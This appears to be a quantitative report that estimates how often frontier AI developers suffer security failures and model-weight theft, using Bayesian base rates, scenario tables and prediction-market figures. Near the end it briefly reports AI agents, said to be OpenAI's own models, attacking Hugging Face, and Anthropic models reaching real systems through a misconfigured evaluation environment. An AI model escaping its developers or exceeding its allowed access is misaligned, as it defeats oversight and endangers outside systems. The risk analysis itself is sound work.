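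A convenient prior for a rate λ is the gamma distribution, in which the plausibility of each λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ). If incidents happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing k incidents in T developer-years is proportional to λ^k × exp(−Tλ). Multiplying these two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The updated estimate is its mean:

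posterior mean = (a + k) / (b + T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Incidents that the prior is worth | 2.4 |
| b | Developer-years that the prior is worth | 10 |
| k | Public failures at the six frontier developers | 7 |
| T | Developer-years in which they happened | 22 |

The ratio a/b has to equal the prior rate, about 0.24. The size of b reflects a judgement about how far the record of other large companies applies to AI developers. Setting b to 10 gives that record a little less than half the weight of the AI companies' own.

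The result is 9.4 ÷ 32 = 0.29 incidents per developer-year, or a 25% chance of at least one in a year. The 95% range is 13% to 40%. The choice of b makes little difference because the prior rate (0.24) and the observed rate (0.32) are close. Weighting the prior as one developer-year of data gives 27%, and weighting it as 40 gives 23%.

They are close partly by luck, because Cyentia counts fraud, outages and customer-data leaks that the AI companies' table leaves out. The table includes source code that a company published by mistake and break-ins by invited researchers, and some of these may never enter Cyentia's database, which is built largely from legal disclosures and lawsuits. If only half of Cyentia's incidents would qualify for the table, *a* falls to 1.2 and the answer falls to 23%.

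Some cases are hard to count under either definition. For example, The Next Web reported that the contractors who ran Mythos Preview with a stolen API key reached no customer data or core networks. If these contractors are not the outsiders already in the table, counting them would make k 8 and the estimate 28%.

A more serious problem is that the model uses the same constant rate for every developer. At 0.29 failures a year, a developer would have four or more in one year only about once in 4,000 years, yet Anthropic had four in 2026. Either Anthropic's rate is well above average, or one failure makes others more likely to happen or to become public, or 2026 was unlike earlier years. The 25% is therefore a reasonable average across developers but a poor forecast for any one of them.

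### Three cases for theft of weights

Outsiders could get the weights in two ways. An intruder who broke in for some other reason might find a route to them, or a capable group might set out to steal them. The expected number of thefts a year is

λ = (i × w) + (c × s)

where the first bracket covers ordinary intrusions and the second covers targeted campaigns.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
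|---|---|---|---|---|
| i: ordinary intrusions a year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Two known cases, scaled up for secrecy |
| w: chance that one reaches and copies the weights | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | Guess |
| c: serious targeted campaigns a year | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Guess |
| s: chance that one succeeds | 2% | 5% | 20% | Guess, informed by security ratings |
| λ: thefts a year | 0.005 | 0.053 | 0.425 | Calculated |
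| Yearly probability of theft | 0.5% | 5% | 35% | Calculated |
| Share of λ from targeted campaigns | 80% | 94% | 94% | Calculated |

Targeted campaigns account for most of the yearly probability in every case, but they also have the least data behind them. In the middle case, doubling the number of ordinary intrusions raises the probability from 5.2% to 5.4%, while doubling the number of campaigns raises it to 9.8%. Better statistics on leaked passwords and open servers would therefore hardly improve the estimate, unless they showed how often campaigns succeed through such mistakes.

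**Ordinary intrusions.** Known intrusions by uninvited outsiders occurred at a rate of 0.09 per developer-year. If the public learns of 30% of such intrusions, the true rate is 0.3, which is the middle value. One of the two known cases involved people who wanted a particular model, so it could count as a targeted campaign instead, but counting it in both brackets would be a mistake.

None of the four known intrusions at frontier developers, including the two by security researchers, reached the weights. But four failures only rule out success rates above 53%, so they can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 5%.

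Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many **targeted campaigns** there are. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that Chinese AI companies are distilling American frontier models. Those campaigns collect a model's outputs, not its weights or credentials, so they don't belong in c.

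**Success rate.** The Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, which should stop criminal gangs but not most state operations. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed on the record that neither had fully reached level 3. She said stopping a capable state would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, which could slow the companies' research.

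These ratings make the middle case look optimistic. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, turns RAND's levels into probabilities. It gives a developer at level 4 a 95% chance of stopping a standard state operation that tries to steal its weights within two months. Such operations could therefore succeed 5% of the time at level 4, and should succeed more often at level 3. The middle case's 5% success rate is plausible only if many of the campaigns come from weaker attackers or give up early. Raising s to 20% and keeping the other middle-case inputs gives a yearly probability of 18%.

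The formula also leaves out staff who steal or lose the weights without any outsider's help. If 200 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a loss, they add 0.02 to λ, which raises the middle case from 5% to 7%. Dean assumes about 1,000 employees at the leading American company worked with weights in late 2024. With that many, the total is 14%, and insiders add more risk than targeted campaigns. Some of this risk may overlap with the risk from targeted campaigns, because a foreign state may recruit insiders.

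### What the clean record does to the three cases

No theft of weights from a closed frontier model is publicly known, which counts against the high case but does not rule it out. The frontier developers that keep most of their weights private together account for about 15 developer-years. If the public learns of 30% of thefts, the chance of hearing of none in that time is 98% in the low case, 79% in the middle case and 15% in the high case.

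If the three cases start out equally likely, the average yearly probability is 13%. Updating on the clean record lowers the chance that the high case is right to 8%, and the average falls to 5%.

For thefts by states, though, the share that becomes public may be closer to 10%. A clean record would then have a 53% chance even in the high case. The high case would still have a 22% chance of being right, and the average yearly probability would be 10%. The equal starting weights are arbitrary, but anyone who thinks the high case describes the past has to explain why about six thefts (0.425 × 15 = 6.4) never became public.

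### Several developers at once

A government or an insurer may care more about whether any frontier model is stolen than about the risk to one company. If five developers each face the middle-case rate independently, the combined rate is 5 × 0.053 = 0.265 thefts a year, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 23%. That chance is 2.5% in the low case and 88% in the high case.

The developers' risks aren't independent, because they buy from some of the same companies. Anthropic traced the three July incidents in which its models reached real systems to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. If several developers had tested models there, the same misconfiguration could have affected all of them.

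How this changes the 23% depends on whether the shared risk is part of each developer's 5% or comes on top of it. Suppose the 0.053 includes 0.02 from a flaw at a common supplier that would expose all five developers at once:

| | Independent | 0.02 of each rate shared |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's yearly chance of theft | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one of five loses weights | 23% | 17% |
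| Chance that all five do | About 1 in 3 million | About 2% |
| Expected number of developers that lose weights | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Sharing suppliers makes a year without any weight theft more likely, but a theft that does happen is more likely to affect every developer. If the 5% doesn't include the risk from the supplier's flaw, the chance of at least one theft rises to 25% instead, and the chance of losing all five models is still about 2%.

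### What forecasters have said

Few forecasts of weight theft have been published, and most come from very small groups. The largest poll of specialists took place at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Dean reports that 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would "most likely" steal the weights of a frontier model from an American developer by the end of 2029, while four were neutral and two disagreed.

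The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of a theft. A respondent could have agreed whether they thought the chance was 55% or 99%. If "most likely" means at least 50%, the respondents who agreed expected at least 0.027 thefts per developer per year, assuming five developers and the 5.1 years to the end of 2029. The middle case is about twice that rate and gives a 74% chance of at least one theft over the same period. People who attend security workshops may be more worried than other specialists, but they also know more about how AI companies protect their systems.

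In Dean's own forecast, the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027, and the American government finds out within a month. Ten participants in a second workshop, in January 2025, had put the chance of such prompt discovery at 46.9% if a state stole weights that year. Dean adjusted this upwards because he expected the government to be watching closely by then. The scenario is his best guess at a sequence of events, so it doesn't give a probability that the theft will happen on schedule. Dean also expected the leading American company's protection of its weights to reach level 3 by December 2026, and the Financial Times' sources later placed OpenAI and Anthropic there or just below.

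In May 2026, the Manifold prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of …* put the chance at 41% that Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that it had suffered a cyberattack and believed the weights of a proprietary model were stolen. The market apparently had 36 traders.

That 41% is high. With less than eight months left, it implies about 0.2 disclosed thefts per year at each of the four companies. If 30% of thefts become public, the chance of a disclosure in that time is 4% in the middle case and 28% in the high case.

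The market was too thin to outweigh the other evidence. Traders bet play money, and new users received 1,000 units free at the time. A single bet of 78 units moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. Two automated traders that bet against a disclosure put the chance at 18% and about 25%. One listed three things that have to happen: someone steals the weights, the stolen material really is weights, and the company discloses the theft.

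Other questions are narrower or have fewer forecasters:

- Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a …* covers thefts from large frontier developers before 2030. It was at 50% in December 2025 with what appear to be three traders, so the figure tells us almost nothing. Its definition is useful, however. It counts complete weights, or a saved copy from a training run that was at least 70% finished, and excludes code, designs and failed attempts.
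- Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question on whether the weights of any frontier lab's AI system will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. The forecasting site had six forecasters on it in December 2024, and the 65% and 57% displayed beside the question aren't clearly the group's forecast. An accidental leak would count, so the answer should be higher than for theft alone.
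- Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July …* asks whether the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 copied out any OpenAI weights. Fourteen forecasters put this at 7% in September. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, recount, so this is a route to losing weights that the two-part formula doesn't cover.

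An older Metaculus question, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), asked whether a leak or hack would release Meta's large model OPT-175B by the start of 2023. Fifty-seven forecasters put the chance at 1%, and it didn't happen. But about two months after the question closed, someone leaked LLaMA, Meta's next major language model, so anyone who had applied the 1% to Meta's models in general would soon have been surprised.

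### Do base rates work when attackers adapt?

Many security specialists would object to this approach. Thieves adapt their methods to defences, and AI is changing the resources an attack requires, so the frequency of past incidents may be a poor guide to next year. A constant yearly rate would also be wrong for theft if states wait until a model is valuable enough and then steal it before the defences improve, which is roughly what happens in Dean's scenario.

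Past rates of public incidents have predicted later rates better than this suggests. In the Cyentia Institute's data, the overall rate for a typical company grew by an average of only about 9% a year between 2008 and 2024, even though intruders' methods changed a great deal. Attacks through web applications and badly configured remote access rose from single digits to 38% and 30% of intrusions, ransomware spread quickly, and accidental disclosures fell steeply as a share of incidents. Using each year's rate to predict the next would usually have given a close estimate, but using the mid-2010s rate of 6.1% to predict 2024 would have given one that was a third too low.

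This favours recent data and short forecasts. One way to apply it to AI companies is to count 2026 in full and halve the weight with each year further back. The seven failures then count as 5.6 and the 22 developer-years as 11. With the same prior as before, the yearly chance of a public incident rises from 25% to 32%. Using 2026 alone gives 37%. These figures would be too high if 2026 was an unusually bad year. Discounting old data also bases the estimate on fewer cases.

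The objection is stronger against the estimate for weights, which isn't based on a series of past thefts. That estimate should be adjusted by changing its inputs and stating the changes. If the middle case's rate doubled every year, the chance of a theft over three years would be 31%, compared with 15% at a constant rate. If a developer instead improved its defences until only 1% of campaigns succeeded, its yearly chance of a theft would fall from 5% to 1.3%.

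Forecasters who reject base rates still need numbers to start from. Dean expected AI to transform both hacking and research within three years, but he started from the Manhattan Project to estimate the proportion of key employees who would be leaking secrets to China. Its record suggested about 0.5% of the 1,000 most important staff, so he assumed five spies or coerced employees at the leading American company in 2024, rising to 20 by the end of 2026.
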